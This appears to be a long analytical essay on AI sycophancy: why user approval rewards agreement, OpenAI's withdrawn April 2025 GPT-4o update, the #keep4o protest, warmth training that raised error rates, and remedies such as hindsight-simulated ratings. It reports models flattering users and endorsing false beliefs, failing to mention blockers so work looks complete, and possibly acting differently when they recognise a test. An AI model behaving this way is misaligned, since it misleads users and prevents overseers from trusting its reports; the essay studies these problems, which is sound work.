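The idea fits Naveed and Fain's results well. On one set of opinion questions, their objective version agreed with the user's stated view 55% of the time, the ordinary one 72% and the strongly sycophantic one 90%. (An assistant that ignored the user's view would agree about half the time.) Suppose, for illustration, that people like 80% best, and that their dislike grows with the square of the distance from it. The penalties are then

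Objective: (80 − 55)² = 625

Ordinary: (80 − 72)² = 64

Strongly sycophantic: (90 − 80)² = 100

An experiment with 50 people per version would probably detect the objective version's large penalty and miss the small difference between the other two.

In Cheng and colleagues' first experiment, half of the replies used a warm, chatty style. Compared with a plain critical reply, a warm critical one raised people's intention to return by 0.23 points, a plain agreeing one by 0.83, and a warm agreeing one by 0.49. Warmth seems to have increased the intention to return when the reply was critical but reduced it when the reply agreed, as one would expect if people can have too much validation. But the pattern was barely significant, and for the intention to return it was no longer significant after the published paper's correction for testing several outcomes.

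The evidence that extra agreement stops attracting people is stronger than the evidence that it repels them. The only clear fall in ratings, in Conlon and Schwardmann's study, was tiny, and it was larger for usefulness than for enjoyment. The more sycophantic version gave a more one-sided set of arguments, so people may have minded the missing information rather than the flattery.

Ordinary assistants already agree with users a great deal. Cheng and colleagues report that 11 AI models affirmed users' actions "49% more often" than people did, and Scientific American's *AI chatbots are suck-ups, and that may be affecting your relationships* repeats this as "49 percent more likely". The figure is a difference in percentage points. In answers to general requests for advice, people endorsed the user's action in 39% of the replies that took a clear position. A rate 49% higher would be 58%, but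 the models averaged 87%, more than twice the human rate.

Stanford University (2026) explains that the 49% covers both the general requests and the Reddit disputes. The gaps between the model and human rates were 48 percentage points for the requests and 51 for the disputes, which average about 49. No percentage increase can be calculated for the disputes because the human rate there was zero by design, since Cheng and colleagues had picked only posts whose authors the forum had blamed. The Decoder correctly reports that the gaps for individual models on the general requests ranged from 38 to 55 points.

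These rates exclude replies that took no clear position, which were most of the replies from people and from every model. Among all replies to the general requests, people explicitly endorsed the user's action in 12%, GPT-4o in 19% and GPT-5 in 39%. By this measure, most models still endorsed users more often than people did, though the gap is smaller than in the headline figure, and two of the 11 models endorsed users slightly less often.

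If users kept rewarding extra agreement and companies kept supplying it, newer models should be more sycophantic than older ones. Conlon and Schwardmann sent their participants' standard opening messages to 54 other models from eight companies. Every model raised more arguments for the user's leaning than against it, but the share of supporting arguments has risen only slightly since 2024, and the rise could be due to chance. If the rise continued, models would take about ten years to match the more sycophantic version in the experiment.

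That may mean companies have already found the level of sycophancy users like. It may also mean that some companies have deliberately limited it after public complaints. The test would miss a model that had become more flattering about people's quarrels, because all the messages concerned the 30 economic decisions.

If users have a preferred level of flattery, that would limit how far feedback pushes assistants towards it, but it wouldn't protect an advisor who contradicts people when they are wrong. In Naveed and Fain's experiment, users liked the objective version least. If their ratings decided which version was kept, the objective version, which held on to correct answers 82% of the time, would lose to one that did so 60% of the time.

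### Coming back for weeks

All the preferences described so far come from people who had used the assistants for between a few minutes and about an hour. Someone who takes an assistant's advice about a job or a marriage might judge that advice differently after seeing the results.

Ibrahim and colleagues followed people for longer. They assigned 1,364 Americans to an affirming, neutral or challenging chatbot, or to no chatbot. Those with a chatbot talked to it 12 times over three weeks. The researchers chose topics in which the user was doing or considering something unwise, such as neglecting sleep or refusing to help someone, so that uncritical support could do harm.

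Throughout the three weeks, users of the affirming chatbot found it more helpful than other users found theirs. They also felt better after talking to it and were more inclined to follow its advice. They felt increasingly understood by it, although it had no memory of earlier conversations. By the end, they were nearly as willing to take a personal problem to it as to close friends and family. They were also slightly less satisfied with their real social lives than users of the neutral chatbot (5.51 versus 5.70 out of 7).

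Users of the affirming chatbot didn't turn against it over three weeks, which is long enough for some bad advice to cause problems. This is some evidence against the hope that people soon learn to distrust a chatbot that flatters them. But many consequences of neglecting one's health or ending a friendship take longer to appear, and nobody told participants whether the advice had been good.

The experiment provides less evidence about whether people return to a chatbot by choice, because participants couldn't switch to another one and earned a $10 bonus for finishing all 12 conversations. About 16% of those with a chatbot dropped out before the end, with no clear difference between groups. People were therefore about as likely to stay with the challenging chatbot as with the affirming one when they had a reason to keep going, but a paying customer might not have such a reason.

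*AI emotional support is better only when chosen* (2026) describes a month-long experiment in which researchers working with OpenAI had people talk to an AI model every day and examined how this changed their later preferences. The researchers varied whether participants discussed personal matters, other matters or anything they liked, but not how much the model agreed with them. To find out whether users stay with a candid assistant, researchers would have to let people switch freely between assistants for months and record how the advice turned out.

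## What happened when companies made a chatbot more or less agreeable?

In April 2025, OpenAI released a more agreeable version of GPT-4o, then the default model for ChatGPT's hundreds of millions of users, and withdrew it within days. The new version flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. Most of what outsiders know about the episode comes from OpenAI's own two accounts, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* and the longer *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025).

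### Why OpenAI released the update

OpenAI trains its models on several reward signals at once. Some reflect whether an answer is correct, safe or in line with the Model Spec, the company's published rules for how its models should behave. Others reflect whether users like the answer. The April update combined changes that staff had tested separately, including fresher data and better use of memory and user feedback. One change added a reward signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings users give ChatGPT's answers.

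Each change had looked beneficial on its own. OpenAI believes that together the changes weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, and that the thumbs-up and thumbs-down data probably made the shift larger.

An invented example shows how changes that look harmless can combine like this. Suppose the main signal scores a correction 1 point above an answer that endorses a false belief, and a new signal scores the endorsement 3 points above the correction. If the new signal gets 15% of the weight, the correction still leads by 0.85 × 1 − 0.15 × 3 = 0.40 points. If another change shifts a further 15% of the weight in the same direction, the endorsement leads by 0.20 points. Strong optimisation can turn even a small lead into a large change in behaviour.

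Before the release, OpenAI tested the model on questions about subjects such as mathematics, coding and personality, and the results generally looked good. It also gave the new version to a small number of users in an A/B test and compared their ratings, preferences and usage with those of other users. The people who tried the new version seemed to like it. Staff had discussed the risk of sycophancy for some time, but none of the tests that informed the release measured it.

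Some expert testers said the model "felt" slightly off, though they were more worried about its tone and style than about sycophancy. OpenAI had to choose between their impressions and its own measurements. It released the update because the users who had tried it liked it.

The release finished on Friday 25 April. By Sunday, staff had concluded that the model was not behaving as it should, and late that night they changed its standing instructions to limit the damage. On Monday they began restoring the previous version, which took about a day. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, told Fortune (2025) that the behaviour clearly went against the Model Spec, which has a section on avoiding sycophancy.

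Two of these steps fit the claim that user approval favours agreement. Training on thumbs data adapted the model to users' ratings. OpenAI also used the A/B test to select between an older and a newer version, and kept the one users seemed to like.

The withdrawal fits less well, because OpenAI judged the model against its own standards and acted within days, too soon for many customers to have left. But staff also checked user feedback that weekend, so the company wasn't simply overruling its users. OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and missed how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time. For example, someone may enjoy a compliment in one answer but tire of compliments after many answers.

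The size of the test may also have mattered. If the update alarmed one user in a thousand, a test on 10,000 people would have included about ten of them. The 500 million people who used ChatGPT each week would have included half a million, enough to produce a large number of complaints.

The thumbs-up and thumbs-down data is a likely cause, but OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment and reported no results from training the model without that data.

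### The campaign to keep GPT-4o

Four months later, OpenAI faced the opposite complaint. On 7 August 2025 it replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5, which it presented as less sycophantic. *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (Wu, 2026) reports that OpenAI also listed less "unhealthy" emotional reliance among GPT-5's improvements. Users protested under the hashtag #keep4o, and Techzine's *OpenAI to kill off GPT-4o, along with other legacy models* reports that the company reversed the decision within 24 hours. Paying customers could then choose GPT-4o again.

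The model stayed available for six more months. On 29 January 2026, OpenAI (2026) announced that it would retire the model on 13 February because only 0.1% of users still chose it each day.

The 0.1% figure understates demand for GPT-4o. The model was no longer the default, and most users couldn't choose it because they didn't pay. If 5% of users had been able to choose it, 0.1% of all users would have been 2% of those with the choice. OpenAI had also confirmed in September that ChatGPT might switch to another model when a conversation turned emotional, whichever model the user had picked. That made GPT-4o less useful to the people who valued it most. Even so, the great majority of subscribers were evidently using other models.

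The campaigners weren't asking for the April version, which OpenAI had already withdrawn, and many of them weren't obviously asking for agreement either. *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (Lai, 2026) examined 1,482 English posts from the first nine days of the protest. About 27% expressed an attachment to GPT-4o as a companion, and 13% described depending on it for work or other practical tasks. One person had used it as a partner in a creative business and lost access to it without notice.

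Others objected mainly to having no choice. Among posts that mentioned losing a choice, 28% used the language of rights, compared with 15% of the rest. Complaints about a lost friend were not clearly more common in those posts.

Wu collected 61,846 posts from August 2025 to March 2026 and used a smaller model, GPT-4o mini, to classify them. About 40% of the posts clear enough to classify gave a reason for keeping GPT-4o. A post could count towards two reasons.

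| Reason for keeping GPT-4o | Share of posts giving a reason |
|---|---|
| Trust, emotional support or a continuing relationship | 37% |
| Style and quality of its answers | 31% |
| Users' rights and fair treatment | 29% |
| No equivalent replacement | 28% |
| Wider social or ethical values | 25% |
| Personalised help and shared history | 11% |

None of these categories records whether people liked GPT-4o because it agreed with them. Someone who praised its empathy might have meant that it took their side in quarrels, or only that it broke bad news kindly. A few posts suggest that their writers disliked being challenged. One user in Lai's sample complained that GPT-5 was "ignoring user emotions, and even daring to make demands".

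Users often called the newer models cold. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026), a clinical comparison of several GPT generations, disputes that they were less empathetic. If they were about as empathetic, users may have missed the familiar manner of GPT-4o, which had been ChatGPT's default for 451 days, long enough for many people to build habits around it.

The protest is poor evidence of how many people wanted GPT-4o. Lai's posts came from only 381 accounts and Wu's from 6,270, an average of almost ten posts each. People who preferred GPT-5, or hadn't noticed the change, had no reason to use the hashtag. The posts are better evidence that some users cared intensely, which can sway a company even when those users are few. An approval rating would have counted each of them the same as someone who barely noticed the change.

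OpenAI said these users' feedback had shaped GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, which had improved personalities and settings for warmth and enthusiasm. OpenAI was adapting to users' wishes, but a warm assistant can still tell people they are wrong. Retiring a model also doesn't show that users have rejected it. OpenAI also retired GPT-5.1 on 11 March 2026, according to its help page *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models*.

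### Users who don't want to be flattered

Some people push for the opposite. For *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI*, Noshin, Ahmed and Sultana (2026) searched Reddit's main ChatGPT forum for words related to sycophancy and found 3,600 posts and about 140,000 comments from the second half of 2025.

Many of these users had found ways to test whether ChatGPT was just agreeing with them. Some gave it ideas they knew were bad, asked the same question from opposite sides, or showed the same work to a rival assistant. One user, who had been relying on ChatGPT for a startup, suggested deliberately weak business plans and found that it supported them all. This user also reported writing instructions that made ChatGPT challenge faulty reasoning, and switching to Grok, a competitor, which had called an offensive joke rude.

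Other users learned to hide their opinions from the chatbot. One recommended asking about the benefits and drawbacks of bananas instead of whether a banana had caused an allergic reaction.

About 8% of the discussion was about instructions for reducing sycophancy. Some users skipped the compliments, and some stopped discussing personal matters with AI. Noshin and colleagues don't estimate how many switched to another assistant, the number that would matter most for selection.

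When users leave because a chatbot flatters them, the company can learn of the problem by asking why they left. Users who instead write a private instruction to stop the flattery have less reason to press thumbs-down, which may hide the problem. The remaining ratings could then come disproportionately from people who like the default or don't notice its flattery. Nobody has measured this, but it would make thumbs data a worse guide to what users as a whole want.

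Forum users also praised sycophancy or related behaviour, with about 10.0% of the discussion positive and 9.5% negative. Some said that validation had helped them recognise abuse or get through a crisis. The near tie means little, because the researchers estimated these shares by counting emotional words in discussions they had found by keyword, which would leave out people who had never thought about sycophancy.

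### What developers report now

After the April episode, OpenAI promised to test for sycophancy before releases, and to let behaviour problems block a release even when users in an A/B test were happy. Anthropic measures sycophancy with an automated audit, in which one AI model plays the user in many scenarios and another grades the conversations. In this audit, the three Claude 4.5 models, released in late 2025, scored 70% to 85% lower than Claude Opus 4.1 for sycophancy and for encouraging delusions.

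Sycophancy seems to have kept declining. In 2026, Anthropic described Claude Sonnet 5 as "markedly improved" on sycophancy compared with Sonnet 4.6. It also reported slightly more "wet blanket" replies, which are too discouraging, dismissive or moralising. Developers need both measures, because a model that discouraged every idea would score well on a test of sycophancy alone.

OpenAI's recent reports are harder to compare. The chapters on health, hallucinations and alignment in the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) have headings for mental-health conversations and for deceiving users, but none for sycophancy. The *GPT-6.2 System Card* (November 2026) includes a test of "blocker deception", which checks whether a model admits that something stopped it from finishing a task. OpenAI said in its launch announcement that, in two tests, the GPT-6.2 models failed to mention obstacles more often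 than GPT-6 Astra did. An assistant that doesn't mention a missing file spares the user bad news, but this isn't quite sycophancy, because the assistant may be trying to make its work look complete.

Better scores may also overstate the improvement, because models increasingly recognise tests, and a model could correct people mainly when it recognises one but still flatter its users. cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, notes that this recognition appeared to shape a choice by Claude Mythos 5.2 in 43% of audit transcripts, up from 32% for Claude Opus 5. Anthropic gave little indication of how the recognition changed the model's behaviour.

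Long conversations are another weak point. In *Models Can Critique Delusions in Isolation but Revert to Affirming Them*, Luthra (2026) ran small tests on several models, mostly Claude Haiku 5.5, with simulated users who made delusional claims. The models could criticise the claims when shown them on their own. When told to be honest, they pushed back during a conversation, but they drifted into agreement again within a few turns.

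Larger, independent testing supports at least part of the improvement. The research group Transluce simulated more than 50,000 conversations between people in mental-health crises and 77 model versions released from May 2024 to July 2026. Newer models responded much better when the crisis was obvious, but they still sometimes struggled with less clear cases, such as requests for stories about suicide.

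Progress in ordinary advice is less certain. Conlon and Schwardmann tested models on economic tasks and found no decline since 2024 in the models' bias towards the user's leaning. Developers may have removed the crudest flattery and the encouragement of delusions but left a milder bias in everyday answers.

Companies still face pressure to make chatbots that please people. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, quotes OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, as saying that upcoming releases will prioritise making models "nice to work with", though that could simply mean models that understand what people want.

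If companies that depend on paying users have made their models less sycophantic, user approval can't be the only thing that decides which advisors survive. In Gujarat, some accurate auditors stayed in business because the regulator valued accuracy. At OpenAI, staff with a written standard overruled a favourable A/B test, though only after the release had drawn complaints. Neither case refutes the narrower claim that approval alone favours agreement, and OpenAI's explanation of the April update supports it. Evidence against it would have to come from an assistant that became more willing to correct users after being trained only on their approval.

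## Does correct advice have to be disagreeable?

Clients may mind being corrected at all, not just bluntness, so an accurate advisor may not be able to keep them by correcting them kindly. In Cheng and colleagues' experiments, a warm tone made no reliable difference to the appeal of agreement. An advisor who tries to sound kind may also correct people less often.

### Training a model to sound warmer

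Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026), in *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, tested that risk on Llama-8b, Llama-70b, Mistral-Small, Qwen-32b and GPT-4o. They took 3,667 chatbot replies from real conversations and had GPT-4o rewrite each one in a warmer style without changing its meaning. They trained each model on the rewritten replies, then compared it with its original version on questions about trivia, common misconceptions, conspiracy theories and medicine.

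The original models got between 4% and 35% of answers wrong, depending on the task. The warm versions' error rates were 7.4 percentage points higher on average, with the smallest rise for trivia (4.9 points) and the largest for medicine (8.6). When the user mentioned feeling sad, the gap grew to 11.9 points.

The gap was also larger, at 11 points, when the user suggested a wrong answer. Only part of that is sycophancy, because the warm versions' error rate was about 7 points higher even when the user gave no opinion. The remaining 4 points or so are a better estimate of how much more often they gave in to the user.

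Extra training can itself damage a model, so the researchers also trained three of the models on the same conversations rewritten in a cold style that was direct, concise and unemotional. The cold versions' error rates ranged from 3 points higher than the originals' to 13 points lower. The warm versions wrote shorter replies, but a 7-point gap remained after adjusting for length. The warm versions did about as well as the originals on standard tests of knowledge and mathematics, except for Llama-8b, which lost 8.6 points on the knowledge test. A developer who relied on those tests would probably have missed the problem.

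These controls make it likely that the warmth training caused the errors, but they don't show that a warm advisor must be less accurate. The rewriting changed more than the tone. According to an earlier version of the paper, *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (2025), the researchers instructed GPT-4o to preserve every fact but also to reassure people and validate their feelings. A model trained this way may start to validate people's beliefs too. The researchers also chose conversations by the type of request, not by whether the user was mistaken, so the models may have seen few examples of a warm correction.

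Ibrahim and colleagues suggest training on such examples, perhaps from skilled therapists, but they didn't try it. When they simply instructed three of the models to be warm, the loss of accuracy was usually smaller and less consistent, though it reached 14 points for Qwen-32b when users held false beliefs. The size of the effect therefore depends on the method, and the researchers don't claim that every way of making a model warm would reduce its accuracy. The results are best read as a side effect of one common training method, in models that are now fairly old.

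### Corrections that readers miss

An assistant can include the right answer in a friendly reply and still fail to correct the user. *Pushback in a Haystack* (2026) tested seven models in five languages with false statements taken from exam questions. In some prompts, a student repeated a false statement and asked for study resources on it. In others, a professor asked for academic papers.

The models pushed back in 65% of their replies to such requests. Typically, fewer than half of those replies said plainly that the statement was wrong. The others used softer phrases, such as "increasingly viewed as an oversimplification". About 29% of all replies combined praise or confirmation with pushback, usually in that order. In an experiment with 300 people, readers could take a reply that contained a correction as neutral or even as agreement, and keep their false belief.

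Correcting clients gently may help an advisor keep them, but a correction can be so gentle that the client doesn't notice it. That client has no reason to hold the correction against the advisor, but doesn't benefit from it either. An advisor who learned only from ratings might therefore keep softening corrections until clients stopped noticing them. A test that passes any reply containing a correction wouldn't detect this change.

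### Do people take candour as badly as advisors expect?

Human advisors also soften criticism or keep it to themselves, often because they expect people to take it badly. In *You can handle the truth*, Levine and Cohen (2018) asked some people to be completely honest with everyone for three days, while others focused on being kind or on how they communicated. They also had people honestly answer difficult personal questions with someone close to them, and give negative feedback to someone close to them (UChicago News, *People can afford to be more honest than they think*). In all the experiments, honesty was more pleasant and brought people closer to others than they had expected.

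*"Just Letting You Know …" Underestimating Others' Desire for Constructive Feedback* (Abi-Esber, Abel and colleagues, 2022) begins with a test in which researchers with lipstick, chocolate or red marker on their faces asked people on a university campus to fill in a survey. Of the 155 people who said they had noticed the mark, four mentioned it to the researcher. The others mostly explained that they hadn't wanted to seem rude or to embarrass the researcher. The possibility that speaking up might have helped appeared in only 3% of the explanations.

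In five further experiments with 1,984 people, participants consistently underestimated how much others wanted this kind of feedback, even when the other person was a friend. Imagining themselves in the other person's place made their estimates more accurate. In a public-speaking contest with money at stake, speakers who received less constructive feedback improved less. Hearing the feedback did not significantly reduce how much recipients valued it.

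Some advisors may therefore be withholding candid advice to avoid a penalty that clients would never impose. If so, such advice can disappear even when no client has penalised it, and advisors who keep quiet never learn that they misjudged their clients.

But the experiments covered fairly easy cases. Abi-Esber and colleagues chose problems that the recipient didn't know about and could fix. Someone with chocolate on their face has no opinion to defend and can confirm the criticism in a mirror, unlike a client who has spent two years on a business plan. Levine and Cohen's participants often spoke to people close to them, who had reasons to be forgiving, whereas a client can hire someone else. Patients were much less satisfied after doctors refused them a referral, so doctors have reason to worry about refusing.

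Candour also isn't always useful. Le and Chopik (2025) conclude in *Harnessing the benefits of honesty* that honest feedback can strengthen relationships, but that needlessly hurtful honesty, such as telling someone you dislike their gift, can damage them. An advisor can leave out such remarks without misleading the client about any decision they have to make.

### Appointing someone to disagree

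A group can also try to make disagreement safe by appointing a devil's advocate to argue against the favoured plan. Because the group has asked for objections, nobody should hold them against the person who raises them. The psychologist Charlan Nemeth doubted that this works as well as sincere dissent, and describes two experiments on it in *How to Make the Best Decisions* (Spirituality & Health, 2018).

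In the first, participants in groups of four discussed by computer how much compensation an injured person should receive. They all favoured less than $150,000. The researchers had written the other members' messages in advance, and in some groups one member argued for a much larger sum. Some participants believed this was the member's real opinion, while others knew the experimenter had asked for a devil's advocate. The arguments were identical. Afterwards, participants who had faced the sincere dissenter listed thoughts on both sides of the case. Those who had faced the devil's advocate listed more thoughts in favour of their original position.

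In the second experiment, which Nemeth and colleagues published in 2001, groups discussed a management problem for eight rounds and then suggested solutions. An accomplice typed the same objections in every version. One version had a sincere dissenter, and the other three had a devil's advocate whose real opinion was unknown, known to be the opposite, or known to match the objections. Only the sincere dissenter led people to suggest more solutions and more creative ones. The devil's advocate's real opinion made no difference.

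Someone assigned to object would object to any plan, so listeners have good reason to discount the objection. It is no more a sign that the plan is bad than a yes-man's agreement is a sign that a plan is good. Only the arguments can help, and people may not bother to examine arguments they regard as a performance. Nemeth adds that people have less reason to engage with someone who is playing a part, because they can't change that person's mind.

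That explanation doesn't account for the result with the devil's advocate whom everyone knew to be sincere. Participants had the same arguments and knew the person's opinion, just as they did with the ordinary dissenter, yet they came up with fewer ideas. Nemeth thinks people take a dissenter more seriously when speaking up shows courage. If so, protecting dissenters from any bad consequences may also make them less persuasive.

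Other studies have found devil's advocates more useful. Roberto (2012) reports that groups with a devil's advocate did much better at solving a mystery than groups without one. This doesn't directly conflict with the earlier results, because Roberto compared a devil's advocate with no advocate, not with a sincere dissenter. The task may matter too, since questioning everyone's assumptions can bring out a clue that somebody forgot to mention. Greitemeyer, Schultz-Hardt and Frey studied groups of three that had to divide money between two options over several rounds. Groups became less inclined to persist with a losing choice when their members had disagreed from the start and one of them also played devil's advocate. The role may work best when it helps people voice disagreements they already have.

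None of these experiments tested whether people would have kept the dissenter in the group. Nemeth says organisations favour using a devil's advocate partly because they hope to avoid the conflict and hostility that sincere dissent causes.

### Contradicting clients who are right

A client would be no better off with an advisor who contradicted everything. *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing* (Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the possible cases with simple arithmetic. A user who believes that 18 − 12 = 5 needs correcting, but if the user believes the answer is 6, a model that replies "5" has contradicted them wrongly.

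Suppose we add a contrarian, who always disagrees with the client, to the earlier model in which an accurate advisor competes with a yes-man. As before, clients are right 70% of the time and the accurate advisor is right 90% of the time. The table shows how often each case occurs in 100 questions.

| | Accurate advisor | Yes-man | Contrarian |
|---|---|---|---|
| Client right, advisor agrees (correct) | 63 | 70 | 0 |
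| Client right, advisor disagrees (wrong) | 7 | 0 | 70 |
| Client wrong, advisor agrees (wrong) | 3 | 30 | 0 |
| Client wrong, advisor disagrees (correct) | 27 | 0 | 30 |

A test that counted only disagreements on the 30 questions clients got wrong would give the contrarian 100%, the accurate advisor 90% and the yes-man 0%. But across all the questions, the contrarian is right on only 30, compared with the yes-man's 70. The rate of inappropriate agreement that Bhattacharjee and colleagues report has the same limitation, since it doesn't count unwarranted challenges.

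Developers can produce something close to this contrarian by accident. *Sycophancy Mitigation Through Reinforcement Learning with Uncertainty-Aware Adaptive Reasoning Trajectories* (2025) tested how models responded when a user suggested the right answer to 1,000 questions they had first answered wrongly. Models trained on examples of resisting sycophancy accepted the correction only 27% to 47% of the time. Models trained with the paper's method, which rewards better reasoning, accepted it 65% to 80% of the time and still resisted false suggestions well. The first group's stubbornness therefore came from how it learned to resist sycophancy, and a crude penalty on agreement could have the same effect.

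Steering, which changes a model's internal activity while it answers, has a similar problem. In Buchan's *Dual-Stance Evaluation of Sycophancy* (2026), a model agreed sycophantically 93% of the time when the prompt was casual but only 5% when it was neutral. Steering against sycophancy reduced agreement with correct statements of hard facts by 3% under the casual prompt and by 30% under the neutral one, where there was very little sycophancy to remove.

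Lee (2026), in *Room to Reconsider*, measured both errors when a user says only that an answer seems wrong and asks whether the model is sure. If *a* is the model's accuracy before the challenge, *c* the share of wrong answers it then corrects, and *k* the share of right answers it abandons, then

change in accuracy = (1 − *a*)*c* − *ak*

Qwen3-4B, a small open model, was right 66% of the time at first. When the user expressed doubt and the model had room for a full reply, it corrected 43.2% of its wrong answers and abandoned 13.6% of its right ones, so accuracy rose by 5.7 percentage points. A test that counted only abandoned answers would have made the user's doubt look harmful. When Lee cut replies off at 96 tokens, or roughly 70 words, the model corrected only 12.3% of its wrong answers, and the gain disappeared.

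A stronger model has more right answers to lose when challenged. The challenge helps only if *a* is below *c* / (*c* + *k*), so a model that starts at 95% benefits only if it corrects its mistakes at more than 19 times the rate at which it abandons right answers.

Lee also tried steering on Qwen3-4B, without letting it reason before its final answer. At the strongest setting, the model stopped abandoning right answers, which it had done 6.1% of the time, but its rate of correcting wrong ones fell from 13.8% to 1.5%, and accuracy didn't improve.

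Telling a model not to be sycophantic isn't a dependable solution either. *SWAY* (Bhalla and Gligorić, 2026) found that such instructions helped moderately and sometimes backfired. Getting models to consider what they would answer if the user had suggested the opposite worked better. It brought sycophancy close to zero in six models, which still responded to real evidence.

Recent commercial models do fairly well when the correct answer is to approve someone's work. *TrussTutor-Bench* (2026) gave models a student's correct solution to a problem in statics, the study of forces on structures at rest, along with the student's insistence that it was wrong. GPT-6 Astra confirmed the solution 96.5% of the time and Claude Fable 5.1 92.5% of the time. The commercial models still rejected the student's correct solution 12.4% of the time on problems they had already solved themselves, with rates ranging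 from 1.6% for Gemini 4 Argon to 25.5% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. In these cases, the model criticised the work because it was agreeing with the student, so a test that counted only criticism would have scored sycophancy as candour.

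## Which changes to feedback keep correct disagreement alive?

A good remedy rewards correct disagreement without rewarding contradiction for its own sake. In Gujarat, the new rules changed who chose the auditors, who paid them and who checked their work. AI developers can change more of the feedback loop, because they also decide when people rate an answer and how the ratings become a reward.

### Rating advice after the outcome

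In ordinary preference training, people rate an answer before anyone has acted on it. Their rating depends partly on what they expect to happen, and the answer itself can raise those expectations. *RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) proposes reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation, in which a language model simulates what the client does with the advice and what happens as a result. The rater judges the advice only after seeing the simulated outcome.

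Suppose a customer would gain 1 from a television with an 8K screen and lose 1 from one without, and the set on offer has a 20% chance of being 8K. If a chatbot claims that it is 8K, the customer may be 90% sure, so buying seems worth 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8. The simulator doesn't use the chatbot's claim, so it values the purchase at 0.2 − 0.8 = −0.6. An honest chatbot that talks the customer out of buying scores 0 either way. The false claim wins on immediate ratings and loses on hindsight ratings. (These numbers are invented.)

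The chatbot can't raise its hindsight score by overselling the product, because the simulator's prediction doesn't depend on the sales pitch. But a very inaccurate simulator would still produce bad ratings. If it predicted a 60% chance of an 8K screen, the purchase would seem worth 0.2, and the false claim would again get the better rating.

Liang and colleagues trained small Llama models to advise on shopping, restaurants and online courses. A larger model played the client and the rater and simulated the outcomes, so the training used no human ratings. Then 200 people each shopped with help from one of two versions of Llama-3-8B. They rated the chatbot from 1 to 5, learned whether anything they had bought met their requirements, and rated the chatbot again.

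| | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on simulated hindsight |
|---|---|---|
| Rating before learning the outcome | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after learning the outcome | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Actual benefit (−1 to 1) | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

People's first ratings of the honest and misleading chatbots were almost the same, so a company that collected only those ratings would have had no reason to prefer the honest one. People rated the misleading chatbot lower once they knew what they had bought. This fits the view that bad advisors get good ratings more because people lack information than because people like pleasant falsehoods.

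Shoppers who bought nothing received no new information before their second rating. Real clients who follow a warning are in the same position, since they never see the loss they avoided. A simulator could show them what would have happened if they had gone ahead.

The experiment is only indirect evidence about sycophancy, because the shoppers had a requirement rather than a mistaken opinion. On a standard sycophancy test where lower scores are better, the original model scored 68.5%, compared with 70.0% after training on immediate ratings and 66.7% after training on hindsight, a small improvement. Shopping also suits the method unusually well, because a product either meets a requirement, such as having an 8K screen, or doesn't. Liang and colleagues acknowledge that advice with long and complicated consequences would need a more elaborate simulation.

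A later paper gives developers a reason not to train the simulator on preferences, although it doesn't test hindsight simulation. *Bradley-Terry Training Can Distort Outcome Probabilities of Initially Accurate Language World Models* (2026) began with a language model that predicted the outcomes of actions accurately. Further training on a truthful judge's preferences moved 33 to 43 percentage points of its probability onto outcomes that never occurred. Training on the outcomes themselves kept that figure at or below 1.4 points.

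Developers could also wait to see how the advice turns out. *Learning through Discernment* (2026) proposes learning from what users do next, such as returning a purchase or cancelling a booking. A customer may thank a chatbot for bad advice but is unlikely to keep a useless product out of politeness. These signals arrive late, though, and people also return things for reasons unrelated to the advice.

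*Aligning Language Models from User Interactions* (2026) uses "hindsight" in a much weaker sense, to mean the user's next message, which the model uses to reassess its previous answer. This helps when a user complains that the model ignored an instruction. But it could also teach the model to give way when a user wrongly objects to a correct answer.

### Raters who didn't write the question

Someone who asks a question with a false premise usually believes the premise, so they may prefer an answer that shares it. Shapira and colleagues use the term "author-coupled" labelling for having people rate answers to prompts they wrote themselves. They conjecture that this produces more sycophantic reward models and assistants than independent labelling does.

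How much independent raters help should depend on how common the mistake is. Suppose people who share the mistake choose the answer that endorses it 80% of the time, and everyone else chooses the correction 80% of the time. If 30% of independent raters share the mistake, the whole group will choose the endorsing answer 38% of the time (0.3 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.2), and training on their choices will make endorsement less frequent. If 70% share it, the group will choose the endorsing answer 62% of the time, and training will make endorsement more frequent. Independent raters would therefore help little with popular misconceptions, such as those in the economics experiment.

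Strangers may also favour agreement because it seems kinder, even when they think the asker is wrong. They know less about the asker's situation, so they may misjudge advice about, say, a family quarrel.

Shapira and colleagues didn't test their conjecture, and the comparison between arena voters and paid HH-RLHF workers gave mixed evidence.

To test this directly, researchers would first record what people believe about a subject and then let them ask about it. They would write two answers of the same length and tone, one endorsing the asker's mistake and one correcting it. The asker, a stranger who shared the mistake, and a stranger who didn't would each rate both answers. Comparing the two strangers' ratings would show the effect of belief, and comparing the asker's ratings with those of the stranger who shared the mistake would show whether people mind being corrected themselves.

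If one group chose endorsement 60% of the time and another 50%, researchers would need about 400 independent ratings from each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. They would also have to train a reward model and an assistant on each group's ratings, because the conjecture covers those too.

Bhattacharjee and colleagues suggest changing the mix of data as well as the raters. If most users in a dataset are right, raters may have good reason to reward agreement, but the reward model may still learn to favor agreement in general. They recommend checking the data by subject, whether each claim is valid, and how open the user seems to correction, then giving more weight to the neglected cases. They didn't train a model on rebalanced data, so they can't say how much this would help.

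Another option is to replace human raters with AI judges or explicit rules, which Shapira and colleagues think their analysis supports. The asker's pride would then no longer affect the ratings, but the AI judges that Bharadwaj and colleagues tested chose flattering answers more often than people did.

### Subtracting a penalty for agreement

If the raters still favour agreement, a developer can correct the reward model's scores before using them. Shapira and colleagues' corrected reward is

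corrected reward = *r* − λ*A*

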